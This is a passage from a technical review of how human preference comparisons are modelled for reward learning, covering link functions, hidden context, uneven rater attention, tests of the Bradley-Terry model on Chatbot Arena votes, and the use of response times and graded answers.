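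McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, proved that under mild conditions a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random-utility model as closely as desired. The approximation works by making the logistic noise very small compared with the utilities, so that nearly all the randomness comes from the distribution of weights. This flexibility is a good reason to use the model, but it also makes a good fit weak evidence that people differ, because a flexible enough mixture over people can produce nearly the same choice probabilities as a single person with unusual noise.

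The two explanations are especially hard to separate when there is only one feature. If half of the population has a weight of 0.5 and half has 1.5, an option that leads by one unit on that feature wins 72.0% of the time, compared with 73.1% if everyone has a weight of 1. It would take about 6,500 answers to that question to separate the two rates by two standard errors, and a slightly lower β would explain the difference anyway.

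Anonymous comparisons can leave the groups in a population undetermined even with unlimited data. Suppose half of a population ranks three options A, B, C and the other half ranks them C, B, A. Every pair then splits evenly. Every pair also splits evenly if half rank them B, A, C and half C, A, B, or if everyone is indifferent and flips a coin. The first two populations produce identical data, but the best compromise differs because everyone's second choice is B in the first and A in the second.

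*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) contrasts anonymous forced choices with answers that let people decline to prefer either option. It includes an impossibility theorem about using forced choices alone for decisions that depend on what a disagreement means. It also cautions that lasting disagreement need not reflect different values, and that people may decline to choose for reasons other than finding the options incomparable.

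### What a pooled fit ranks

A learner that ignores these differences still returns a single set of utilities. For example, a population might contain two groups, with everyone again following the logistic link with β = 1.

| Group | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority (60%) | 12 | 2 | 0 |
| Minority (40%) | −10 | 2 | 0 |

The majority almost always picks A and the minority almost never does, so A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. Both groups pick B over C 88% of the time. No increasing link can fit these shares. A does equally well against B and C, which implies that B and C have the same utility, but B clearly beats C.

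With unlimited data split equally among the pairs, a logistic fit gives utilities of 0.99 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C. It ranks B first and predicts that A will beat B 47% of the time. A actually beats B 60% of the time and has a higher average utility, 3.2 compared with 2 for B.

This happens because a logistic fit ranks options by their total wins, so B's large margin over C counts in its favour against A. The same property guaranteed a correct ranking when only the link was wrong. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that this amounts to a voting rule called the Borda count, which scores each option by its average probability of beating the others. The theorem assumes that every pair is equally likely to come up and that the learner can give each option any utility.

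They use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects the answers but that the learner does not see, such as the respondent's identity or the instructions a rater followed. If hidden context shifts each option's utility by an independent random amount from the same distribution, the fitted utilities still rank the options in the order of their average utilities. This is the random-utility model again, so a single link exists. The two-group example doesn't meet this condition, because hidden context shifts the utility of A by a large amount and doesn't affect B or C.

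Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no algorithm can always recover the order of average utilities from such comparisons. In the example with two groups, if the minority valued A at −20 instead of −10, A's average utility would fall from 3.2 to −0.8, below both B and C. Yet the answers would hardly change, because the minority already rejects A almost every time. A different link or a better voting rule cannot supply the missing information about how strongly the minority dislikes A.

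With a pooled fit, the majority could also make A finish first by pretending to prefer C to B as strongly as it really prefers B to C, because B would then lose enough comparisons. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that annotators who know how the learner works have an incentive to misreport in this way.

### Detecting hidden context in training data

Their proposed remedy is to learn a distribution of utilities for each option. One version fits a mean μ and a standard deviation s for each option and predicts that A beats B with probability

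Φ((μ(A) − μ(B))/√(s(A)² + s(B)²)).

This is a probit link whose steepness differs from pair to pair. A second version gives each option a probability for each of several fixed utility levels. The ratio r² measures hidden context. It is the variance of the options' mean utilities divided by the sum of that variance and the average variance within options. It equals 1 if the visible features explain all the variation, and it falls as hidden context matters more.

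They tested it on Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, which combines comparisons of chatbot responses by helpfulness with comparisons by harmlessness. In the first version, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data, 0.77 for the harmlessness data and 0.53 for the two combined. In the second, it was 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. Both versions detected the mixture of instructions without labels for it. However, r² differs so much between versions that a single figure means little without a comparable dataset as a baseline. Ordinary inconsistency also lowers r², so a low r² doesn't show that people hold different values.

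Siththaranjan and colleagues collected prompts designed to trick chatbots into giving harmful answers and checked whether each reward model scored the harmful response above a safe one. A standard model did so for 4% of prompts when trained on harmlessness data, 52% when trained on helpfulness data and 25% when trained on both. The second version of their method reduced the 25% to 13% when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its utility distribution. This scoring penalizes responses that would score well under one set of instructions and badly under the other. Accuracy on ordinary helpfulness comparisons was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model.

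Both versions treat the two options' utilities as independent, although the same rater judges both. This matters little in the two-group example, because only A's utility varies between the groups. But if raters who value one option more also tend to value the other more, the method can misestimate how much people disagree about either option.

### Questions that get too little attention

A population that agrees completely can produce the same answers as the two groups. In Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, β varies from one question to the next, because some differences are easy to see and others take effort to notice. The log-odds of choosing the first option are

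ℓ = η + βt,

where t is the utility gap the respondent would perceive after full deliberation and η is a default, such as a tendency to pick the first answer shown. Two responses from a chatbot may split raters evenly because they are equally good. They may also do so because one contains a serious error that most raters miss. A logistic learner infers a small gap in both cases.

Xing derives an exact condition for a set of choice probabilities to fit the Bradley-Terry model. Around every closed loop of compared options, the log-odds must add up to zero. For three options, this means

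ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) + ℓ(C,A) = 0.

The condition is necessary because each log-odds would equal a difference between two utilities, and these differences sum to zero around a loop. It is sufficient because fixing one option's utility and adding up the log-odds along any path to another option gives that option's utility. The condition holds if β is the same for all pairs and there are no defaults, but uneven attention generally violates it.

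A logistic fit still converges when the condition fails. If all the log-odds are small, Xing shows that the fitted utilities r are approximately those that minimize

Σ ρ(i,j) · [ℓ(i,j) − (r(i) − r(j))]²,

where ρ(i,j) is the share of questions that compare i with j. The result therefore depends on which pairs the survey asks about, as well as on people's values.

In Xing's example, the true utilities of A, B and C are 2, 1 and 0. Attention is uneven, so the log-odds are ε for A over B, ε for A over C and 5ε for B over C. In every pair, most respondents pick the better option. But if the survey asks about each pair equally often, the fitted utilities are about 2.67ε for A and 3.33ε for B, so B ranks first. By the formula above, A would rank first if the survey compared A with B more than twice as often as each of the other pairs.

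With ε = 0.4, the better option wins 60%, 60% and 88% of the time, almost the same shares as the two groups produced. The logistic fit again ranks B first, but the right response is different. With the two groups, someone has to decide how much weight to give a minority's strong objection. In Xing's example nobody disagrees, and respondents would support A more strongly if they examined its differences from B and C more carefully.

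Comparisons alone cannot settle which explanation is correct. Xing proves that if defaults can vary freely between pairs, any utilities can fit the data. Without defaults, any utilities that agree with the majority on every pair can fit, given suitable levels of attention, so the data determine the order of the utilities but not the distances between them. Some defaults can't be detected from comparisons. If raters favour concise answers by a fixed amount, the log-odds still add up to zero around every loop, and the learner treats conciseness as part of the reward.

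Neglected questions can take thousands of answers to resolve. Under Xing's bound, determining which of two options is better with at most a 5% chance of error takes at least 81 answers when βt is 0.2 and at least 8,100 when it is 0.02. More careful reading can raise β and reduce the number needed.

### Traces of uneven attention

Xing looked for violations of the loop condition in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two language models. Xing dropped ties and kept pairs with at least 100 remaining votes, which left 32 models and 15,001 votes. The part of the log-odds that no set of utilities can reproduce made up 4.2% of their total squared size. Sampling error alone would produce 2.5% on average, and a share this large less than 1% of the time.

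Strictly, this rejects only scalar scores combined with a logistic link, although Xing interprets it as a rejection of every scalar score. Log-odds also fail to add up under other links, but a probit link would probably not account for the excess. If A beats B and B beats C with log-odds of 0.9 each, normal noise implies log-odds of 1.87 for A over C instead of 1.80. Additive scores then fail to reproduce only about 0.04% of the total squared size of the three log-odds. Xing acknowledges that combining votes from different people and prompts could also cause the violation. The violation weakens when ties count as half a win for each model, and the misfit is small, roughly 0.0013 bits per vote after correcting for sampling error. The ranking of the models could therefore still be nearly right.

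A second dataset shows directly that β differs between people. Twenty-five people made 31,854 judgments about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle, so the experimenters knew the true gap in every trial. The slope of the fitted logistic curve ranged from 0.45 to 2.70 across participants. A single choice provided 0.33 bits about which bar was closer but almost none about the size of the gap. Response time provided 0.035 bits about the size. People took 2.2 seconds on average when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

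Xing recommends recording response times for this reason. They would help most if response times for hidden differences were distinguishable from those for close decisions. A rater who never notices a factual error, for example, has no reason to hesitate over it. Comparing bars could not test this because nothing about the bars was hidden.

### Errors that follow the features of the options

In robot training, researchers can control which answers are wrong. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) trained simulated robots on comparisons between short clips of movement. A scripted teacher identified the better clip in every pair, and the researchers reversed some of its answers. They compared random reversals with reversals that targeted certain pairs, such as clips with similar movements or with very different joint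 forces. In another version, they reversed the answers on pairs that the learner's current reward model scored nearly equally.

The learner used RIME, a method that filters out or reverses answers that strongly contradict its current reward model. This works well for errors on easy questions but less well for errors on pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards, because those errors barely contradict the model. The table gives the average final score when 30% of answers were wrong.

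| Wrong answers | Walker | HalfCheetah | Quadruped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spread at random | 363 | 473 | 313 |
| On similar clips | 517 | 381 | 214 |
| On clips with different joint forces | 625 | 440 | 216 |
| On pairs with nearly equal predicted rewards | 498 | 182 | 195 |
| On pairs both similar and nearly equal | 369 | 295 | 156 |

Every targeted pattern did less harm than random errors for the Walker robot and more harm for the other two. Each figure is an average of only five runs, with standard deviations mostly between 70 and 230, so many of the differences could be due to chance. The evidence that the location of errors matters is stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the patterns. RIME often did worse than methods that don't filter errors, so a filter built for random mistakes may not help with structured ones.

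Reversing every answer below a threshold also produces more errors than human uncertainty would. People who can't tell two clips apart pick the better one about half the time, whereas this teacher always picked the worse one.

A test with a vision-language model as the teacher is a more natural example. On a pole-balancing task, the smallest model Li and colleagues tried gave the wrong answer 46% of the time. The agent still scored −201, compared with −2,237 when the same share of answers was wrong at random. Most of the model's mistakes were on nearly identical images, where a wrong answer distorts the reward only slightly. With the two larger models, which made fewer errors, random errors did less harm than the model's own, although each of those comparisons used a single run.

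### Forced answers under inner conflict

Even one attentive person's choices may depend on more than the utility gap. Flanigan and Si examined transcripts of interviews in which 20 people each talked through three kidney-allocation decisions. They found signs of indecision, such as hedging or going back and forth, in 18 of the 20. The transcripts don't show how these people would have behaved if forced to choose, so Flanigan and Si simulated several possibilities.

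Take again the respondent with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 on two features and logistic noise with β = 10, now with both indecision thresholds at 0.25, the value they used. In one question, A leads by 0.4 on the first feature and trails by 0.3 on the second. In another, A leads by 0.8 and trails by 0.9. The utility gap is 0.12 both times, so the logistic link predicts that the respondent will pick A 77% of the time. On the first question, the respondent's preference is clear enough that they choose as the link predicts. On the second, the considerations on both sides are much stronger, and the respondent is conflicted. A conflicted respondent who flips a coin picks A half the time, one who follows the weightiest feature always picks A, and one who favours candidates like themselves always or never picks A, depending on which candidate they resemble.

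The learner assumed the logistic link throughout and kept asking questions until its estimate settled. The utility loss from these habits was small on average but reached 39% of the utility at stake in the worst case, as the earlier comparison of regret measures showed. When respondents followed the logistic link even while conflicted, the weight error was negligible.

Two of the habits shifted the learned weights in predictable directions. When respondents chose by the feature they weighted most heavily, its weight was overestimated in 38 of 40 runs, with an average error of +0.13 across all 40. When respondents favored patients similar to themselves, the learned weights shifted in 35 of 40 runs towards features on which the respondents scored highly. Using these weights to allocate kidneys would give an advantage to patients who resemble the people surveyed. Survey designers can avoid forcing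 a choice by letting respondents report indecision.

### When the utility function is wrong

A misfit can also come from the utility function. Reward learning for robots usually assumes that people compare two clips by adding up the rewards within each. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how far each clip falls short of the best possible behaviour. They call this shortfall regret, which here describes a clip and not the cost of acting on wrong preferences. If a clip's outcome involves no chance, its regret is

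V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the total reward that an optimal agent would collect from that position onwards.

Suppose a robot loses one point per step until it reaches a goal, and two clips each start five steps away. In one, the robot takes two steps towards the goal, and in the other it takes two steps away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on total reward predicts even odds with any symmetric link. The first clip has a regret of −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 and the second a regret of −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4. With a logistic link and β = 1, the regret model predicts that people will pick the first clip 98% of the time. The predictions differ even if both models use the same link, because one applies it to total reward and the other to regret.

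The usual model, which compares total reward, can also fail to identify what the robot should do. Changing the reward per step from −1 to +1 adds the same amount to any two clips of equal length, so the predicted choices stay the same. But a robot that earns a point per step does best by never reaching the goal. Regret depends on what an optimal agent would do, so under a regret model the two rewards predict different choices. Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited comparisons generated by regret are always enough to recover a reward function with the right optimal behaviour, and that comparisons generated by total reward sometimes aren't.

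They also collected comparisons on a simulated delivery task from people recruited online. The regret model predicted these answers better and led to behaviour closer to what people wanted. But it assumes that people can recognize good decisions, and someone without experience of a task may judge mainly by what happens on screen.

A wrong utility function can still fit the comparisons perfectly. Flanigan and Si describe someone who has to allocate a good on two occasions and mainly wants both recipients to benefit equally, but slightly prefers one of them, a family member. In a single comparison, giving the good to either person might increase or reduce equality, depending on the other occasion. If the respondent weighs both possibilities, these effects cancel and only the preference for family affects the answer. A learner that fits these answers perfectly can therefore recommend giving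 the good to the family member both times. If equality has 90% of the weight, that rule loses 0.85 units of utility, compared with 0.90 for the worst possible rule.

### Choosing the repair

The causes leave different traces, but a researcher needs more than anonymous choices to see most of them.

| Observation | Likely cause | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with the same gap get the same shares, but the shares don't follow the assumed curve | Wrong link | Mixture or free-form curve |
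| People repeat their own answers but disagree with each other | Different utilities | Separate weights for each person or group |
| Nearly even splits become lopsided when people get more time or help | Low attention | Better conditions for judging |
| The same person wavers on strong trade-offs but not on mild ones with the same gap | Inner conflict | Answers that allow indecision |
| Errors follow a property that the utility function omits, such as where a clip ends | Wrong utility function | Add the property |

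These patterns can overlap. If the learner leaves out a feature that matters only to some people, respondents will give the same answers when asked again but disagree with each other, as in the second row, and adding the feature may explain only part of the disagreement. In the allocation example, none of the five patterns would appear. To learn that the respondent cares about equality, a researcher would have to ask about both occasions together.

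## Testing a noise model, and evidence that makes it matter less

A researcher can check the assumed curve against the survey's answers, but only if the questions are varied enough. If a survey has as many choice rates as weights to fit, a wrong curve can reproduce every rate exactly, as it did in the example with weights of 1 and 3. The same problem arises when each item has its own utility. With n items, the fit can adjust n − 1 gaps between utilities, so only the pairs beyond the first n − 1 can contradict the model. If a survey compares only A with B, B with C, and C with D, no pairs are left to test the model. Comparing every pair among 21 items leaves 190 pairs for the test.

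A noise model is hard to test on training data with only two responses per prompt, because a sufficiently flexible reward model can give each pair whatever reward gap fits the human judgments under the assumed link. Only the network's tendency to give similar responses similar scores limits this freedom.

### Predicting answers the model has not seen

The most general test compares two noise models by their held-out log-likelihood. The researcher sets some answers aside at random, fits both models to the rest, and sums the log probabilities that each model assigns to the answers set aside. The higher total indicates better predictions. Because those answers weren't used for fitting, a flexible model doesn't score higher just for fitting chance variation in the rest.

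Counting correct predictions is much less useful, because every symmetric link predicts that the respondent will pick the option with the higher utility. *On the Predictive Properties of Binary Link Functions* (Gündüz and Fokoué, 2015) proves that logistic and probit models always give the same outcome the higher probability. The proof treats the two sets of fitted weights as multiples of each other, which is only approximately true. In the paper's experiments, differences appeared as the number of features grew.

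Even with held-out log-likelihood, it takes a lot of data to tell these two links apart. Suppose a respondent with normal noise answers 500 questions with a gap of 0.8 and 500 with a gap of 2.4, and picks the better option 78.8% and 99.2% of the time. A logistic curve that matches the first rate predicts 98.1% for the second, so the learner must distinguish about 4 errors in 500 answers from about 10. A one-sided test at the 5% level would reject the logistic curve less than half the time. On another 1,000 answers, the best-fitting logistic curve would have a higher log-likelihood than the true normal curve about a fifth of the time.

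Chambers and Cox reached a similar figure in 1967. They calculated the power of a test of the logistic curve against the normal one, and of the reverse test, for experiments with three dose levels, and found that even modest sensitivity required about 1,000 observations. Giles (2016), in *Choosing Between the Logit and Probit Models*, reports that Chen and Tsurumi also needed at least 1,000 observations when they compared five model-selection criteria in 2010. None worked well when the two outcomes were about equally common, and only two worked otherwise.

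Heavier tails are easier to detect. In *Parametric Links for Binary Choice Models*, Koenker and Yoon (2006) assume that the noise follows Student's t distribution, whose degrees of freedom ν set the weight of the tails. The link is the very heavy-tailed Cauchy at ν = 1 and approaches the probit as ν grows. A learner can estimate ν along with the weights and test whether a particular value of ν fits. Koenker and Yoon suggest using at least 500 observations and warn that links with ν above 6 are hard to tell from a probit.

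In their simulations, when the true value of ν was 2, a test rejected ν = 1 53% of the time with 500 observations and 84% with 1,000. When the true value was 6, the test rejected ν = 1 almost every time. With 500 observations and Cauchy noise, the probit model's predicted probabilities were off by 6.5 percentage points on average, compared with 2.0 when the learner estimated ν. With ν = 6, the average errors were 1.3 points for the probit model and 1.2 when the learner estimated ν.

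Inferred preferences can be roughly right even when a test clearly rejects the assumed noise model. Koenker and Yoon fitted several links to data on factory workers quitting, using real worker characteristics but artificially generated quit dates. The t link, with an estimated ν of 0.43, fitted far better than the probit and gave very different probabilities of quitting, but the ratio of any two feature weights changed by at most about 13%. The better link is therefore needed to forecast how many workers will quit, but it would do little to improve a ranking of workers by risk.

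### Calibration by size of gap

A calibration plot shows where a model goes wrong. For each held-out question, the researcher uses the model to calculate the probability that the respondent will pick the option with the higher fitted utility. The researcher groups questions with similar gaps in fitted utility and, for each group, plots the observed share of these picks against the average predicted probability. If the model is right, the points lie close to the diagonal.

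The following table shows logistic fits to two simulated respondents with unlimited data. The questions vary one feature and are spread equally over four gaps. One respondent has normal noise with a standard deviation of 1.7, and the other follows the logistic link with β = 1 but flips a coin on 10% of questions.

| True gap | Normal noise: observed | Normal noise: predicted | Coin flips: observed | Coin flips: predicted |
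|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 72.2% | 73.9% | 70.8% | 68.0% |
| 2 | 88.0% | 88.9% | 84.3% | 81.9% |
| 3 | 96.1% | 95.8% | 90.7% | 90.6% |
| 4 | 99.1% | 98.5% | 93.4% | 95.4% |

With normal noise, the model predicts too few mistakes on close questions and too many on easy ones, and with coin flips it does the reverse. For the discrepancy at a gap of 4 to reach two standard errors, we would need about 1,000 answers at that gap with normal noise and about 640 with coin flips. The earlier estimate of 160 answers for coin flips was based on a logistic curve with the correct slope at zero. Here the fit lowers the slope, which reduces the discrepancy.

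Overfitting can produce a pattern like the one from coin flips. A reward model that has memorized its training answers will predict new ones too confidently, especially at large gaps. If a model with few weights, trained on many answers, shows the same pattern, overfitting is unlikely to be the cause.

A model can also look well calibrated because its errors cancel within a group. In the population split between two features, three questions with the same average utility gap had shares of 88%, 74% and 56%. A model that predicted 73% for all three would look almost perfectly calibrated. The researcher can find such errors by dividing each group by another property, such as how strongly the features conflict.

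### Asking the same question again

Repeating a question measures a choice probability without assuming anything about the curve. If a respondent independently picks an option with probability p each time, two answers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)².

On some of the questions repeated in all ten sessions of the kidney study, participants departed from their own majority choice 10% to 18% of the time. If these are the true error rates, two answers to the same question would agree 82% of the time at the 10% rate and 70% at the 18% rate. The gap for the more consistent question would be 1.45 times the gap for the other under the logistic link and 1.40 times under the probit link. On questions this difficult, the choice between the two links hardly matters. The links diverge on easy questions, but comparing them there would take far more than ten repetitions.

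Counting how often respondents depart from their own majority answer understates the noise when preferences are weak. Someone who flips a coin in all ten sessions departs from their majority answer only 38% of the time on average, because the majority answer is whichever side came up more often. Respondents who remember their earlier answers also look more consistent than they are.

The order of the answers helps separate noise from a change of mind. Suppose a participant picks A in eight sessions and B in two. If the answers are independent and the preference is stable, the two B answers are equally likely to fall in any of the 45 possible pairs of sessions, so the chance that both come in the first two or both in the last two is only 2 in 45. One such participant proves little, but many would suggest that preferences shifted, a problem that a new link function would not fix. Keswani and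 colleagues describe several forms such a shift could take: a respondent might simplify the rule to save effort, start considering more information, or adopt different values.

### Checking triples

Xing's loop condition gives a direct test of the logistic link. For three options, it requires ℓ(A,B) + ℓ(B,C) = ℓ(A,C), where ℓ(A,B) is the log-odds of picking A over B. To test another link, the researcher replaces the log-odds with the gap that link assigns to each observed share. For the probit link, the gap is the inverse cumulative normal distribution applied to the share.

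With n answers per pair, the variance of each estimated log-odds is about 1/(np(1 − p)), where p is the choice probability. The variance of the difference between the two sides is the sum of the three variances. The next table gives the expected result for three sets of options and the number of answers per pair at which the violation equals two standard errors.

| Noise | Utility gaps | Sum of the two shorter log-odds | Longest log-odds | Answers per pair |
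|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, spread 1 | 1, 1 and 2 | 3.34 | 3.76 | 1,300 |
| Normal, spread 1 | 0.3, 0.3 and 0.6 | 0.961 | 0.973 | 390,000 |
| Logistic with 10% coin flips | 1, 3 and 4 | 3.17 | 2.65 | 490 |

The direction of the violation shows which way the tails depart from the logistic curve. If the longest comparison is more lopsided than the others imply, respondents make fewer errors on easy questions than the logistic link predicts, and if it is less lopsided, they make more. The middle row shows why a survey of close decisions can't reveal how the tails behave.

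A preference for the option shown first can cause a false alarm. If it adds the same amount b to each log-odds, the left side of the equation contains b twice and the right side only once. Frauen and colleagues remove this bias by averaging the log-odds over the two orders of each pair. They then fit additive scores to the averages by least squares. With three options, each fitted log-odds differs from its average by a third of the amount by which the averages violate the equation.

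A failed triple check also doesn't prove that the link is wrong, since uneven attention and differences between people can cause the same failure. A researcher who suspects one of these can check whether any increasing link could fit by comparing the order of the choice probabilities, as Shah and colleagues did in their four-car example. A single triple with a consistent order is not enough for this check, because some increasing curve always fits it.

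### Testing a whole table of comparisons

With many items, checking each triple separately wastes data because triples share pairs. Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, analyse a single test for the whole table. They measure deviation by the distance between the true choice probabilities and the closest table the Bradley-Terry model can produce, which is roughly the typical error per pair. They ask how large this distance must be for a test to detect it reliably.

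If every pair of n items has k comparisons, the smallest detectable deviation is proportional to 1/√(nk), and no test can improve on that rate. More items help even if k stays small, because the number of pairs grows faster than the number of utilities to fit. Halving the detectable deviation takes either four times as many comparisons per pair, which quadruples the total number of comparisons, or four times as many items, which multiplies the total by about 16.

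Makur and Singh (2025), in *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, extend the test to any fixed link that meets certain smoothness conditions, including the probit. The procedure has four steps:

1. Split the answers for each pair into two halves.
2. Fit the utilities to one half by maximum likelihood, using the link under test.
3. Use the other half to estimate the squared difference between the true and fitted probability for each pair, and add up these estimates.
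4. Reject the link if the total exceeds a threshold.

Step 3 needs a correction for chance. If the first item wins z of the k comparisons in the second half, and the fitted probability is q, the obvious estimate is (z/k − q)². But even when the model is exactly right, this averages p(1 − p)/k, where p is the true probability. Makur and Singh instead use

z(z − 1)/(k(k − 1)) + q² − 2qz/k,

whose average is exactly (p − q)². To set the threshold, they simulate many tables from the model under test and take the value that 95% of the simulated totals fall below.

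Makur and Singh applied the test to votes from Chatbot Arena, the LMSYS chatbot leaderboard. They tested groups of 5 to 21 models, starting with those that appeared most often in the data, and repeated each test with different random splits. In small groups, about 10% of the splits exceeded the threshold, so both the logistic and the probit link fitted fairly well. With 21 models, about 60% exceeded it. They suggest groups of about nine models for an accurate fit.

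The increase doesn't necessarily mean that larger groups fit worse, because with the same number of votes per pair, the test detects smaller deviations when there are more models. More importantly, replacing the logistic link with the probit did not remove the misfit. Makur and Singh also recorded which response came first, so a preference for one position would count as a deviation under either link. Together with Xing's small but significant violation in votes from the same site, this suggests that the misfit comes mainly from factors the scores leave out, such as differences between prompts or voters, rather than from the thickness of the logistic tails.

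The 2024 paper shows that even a small deviation, proportional to 1/√n, can make a Bradley-Terry ranking differ from the order of average win rates. The paper fits the model with a spectral method, which derives the scores from a random walk between items. If every pair appears equally often, a maximum-likelihood fit ranks items by their total wins, so it can't produce this disagreement.

### What response times add

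When people take longer to choose between two options, they often value them more equally. A quick answer means the difference in value was probably large, so a learner can use response times, along with how often people err, to infer the size of the difference. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer showed in 2021 that response times can reveal which option has the higher utility even if the noise distribution is unknown.

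Each time a respondent compares A and B, they perceive a noisy utility gap, equal to A's true utility minus B's, plus noise with a mean of zero. They pick A if the noisy gap is positive and B if it is negative, and they answer faster the further it is from zero. The noise need not be symmetric, and its distribution can differ from pair to pair. If, for every time limit s, the respondent chooses A within s at least as often as B, then A's utility is at least as high as B's.

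The proof is short. An answer arrives within s exactly when the noisy gap is at least some distance c from zero, and a shorter limit means a larger c. The condition therefore implies that the noisy gap is above c at least as often as it is below −c, for every c. The mean of any random quantity X equals the integral over c from zero to infinity of

P(X > c) − P(X < −c).

If this difference is never negative, the mean of the noisy gap is not negative either. That mean equals the true utility gap because the noise averages zero.

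In the following example, respondents pick A 60% of the time in both questions.

| Time limit | Question 1: A | Question 1: B | Question 2: A | Question 2: B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 30% | 10% | 5% | 20% |
| 2 seconds | 50% | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| None | 60% | 40% | 60% | 40% |

If A also leads at every limit between those shown, question 1 reveals that A's utility is at least as high as B's. In question 2, most quick answers are B. Respondents might have a few strong impressions in favour of B and many weak ones in favour of A, so the majority alone does not show which utility is higher. A learner with a symmetric link would infer the same utility gap from both questions.

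In most comparison surveys, random ordering and similar noise for both options make symmetric noise a reasonable assumption, and a majority is then enough to show which option is better. Response times can still help compare gaps. If the noise is symmetric, the noisy gap is at or above the true gap exactly half the time. For an option that wins more than half of its comparisons, the comparisons in that half are its fastest wins. The learner therefore finds the response time by which the option has won half of all its comparisons, and a shorter time indicates a larger gap.

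Suppose A beats C 80% of the time, B beats C 70% of the time, and nobody has compared A with B. The comparison uses the response time by which 62.5% of A's wins have occurred and the time by which 71.4% of B's have. If these are 1.8 seconds for A and 1.5 seconds for B, B's shorter time means it has the larger utility gap over C, and therefore the higher utility, even though A beats C more often. Any single link would rank A first. The response-time ranking can put B first because it allows the noise to differ between the two pairs.

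This depends on speed having the same relationship to the noisy gap in every comparison. If C's rival is described in a longer text in one pair than in the other, reading time alone could reverse the result. Random clicks also distort the result, because they are fast and look like strong preferences. They do less harm to the condition for a single pair, since they add equally to the fast answers for A and for B and so don't change the sign of the difference.

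### Measuring the gap from time and choice

A learner can get more information from response times by assuming a model of how people decide. In the drift-diffusion model from psychology, evidence accumulates at an average rate v, proportional to the utility gap, with random fluctuations of variance 1 per unit of time. The respondent picks A when the total reaches a and B when it reaches −a. The probability of choosing A is then 1/(1 + exp(−2av)), which is the logistic link again. If a choice of A counts as 1 and a choice of B as −1, the average choice is tanh(av) and the average decision time is (a/v)·tanh(av). Dividing the average choice by the average time gives v/a, so the learner can calculate the relative size of the utility gap directly from these two averages.

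Response times are most useful where choices are least informative. With a = 1, doubling v from 2 to 4 raises the share of choices for the better option only from 98.2% to 99.97%, but it cuts the average decision time from 0.48 to 0.25. Separating the two cases by two standard errors would take about 230 choices, but only about eight response times.

These numbers assume that the learner can observe decision time separately, but real response times also include reading and clicking. If these add a constant 1 unit and the learner ignores them, doubling v multiplies the estimated gap by only 1.23. For long chatbot responses, differences in reading time could easily exceed differences in decision time. Even in Xing's data on tilted bars, which involved no reading, little could be inferred about the size of the gap from a single response time. The method also replaces an assumption about the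 link with a more detailed one about the decision process. Researchers should test that assumption on pairs with known gaps where possible.

### Graded answers

Researchers can also ask directly how strong a preference is. Keswani and colleagues mention this as an alternative to plain comparisons, along with rankings, bids and explanations of the respondent's motives. A question might offer the answers "A is much better", "A is slightly better", "B is slightly better" and "B is much better". Researchers commonly model these answers by assuming that the respondent says "much better" when the noisy gap is more than a threshold c from zero.

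With logistic noise, β = 1 and c = 2, one graded answer provides about six times as much Fisher information about the gap as a plain choice when the gap is 4, but only 18% more when the gap is zero. The threshold also gives the learner another fixed point on the curve, much as reports of indecision do.

But the learner has to assume that a respondent uses the same threshold throughout, or estimate how it changes. People may also differ in what they call "much better". If the true gap is 2, a respondent with a threshold of 2 says "A is much better" half the time, but one with a threshold of 3 says so only 27% of the time. A learner that assumes a threshold of 2 for both would infer from this share alone that the second respondent's gap is 1. Giving each person a separate threshold would correct this, but a survey of thirty questions can estimate those extra parameters only roughly.
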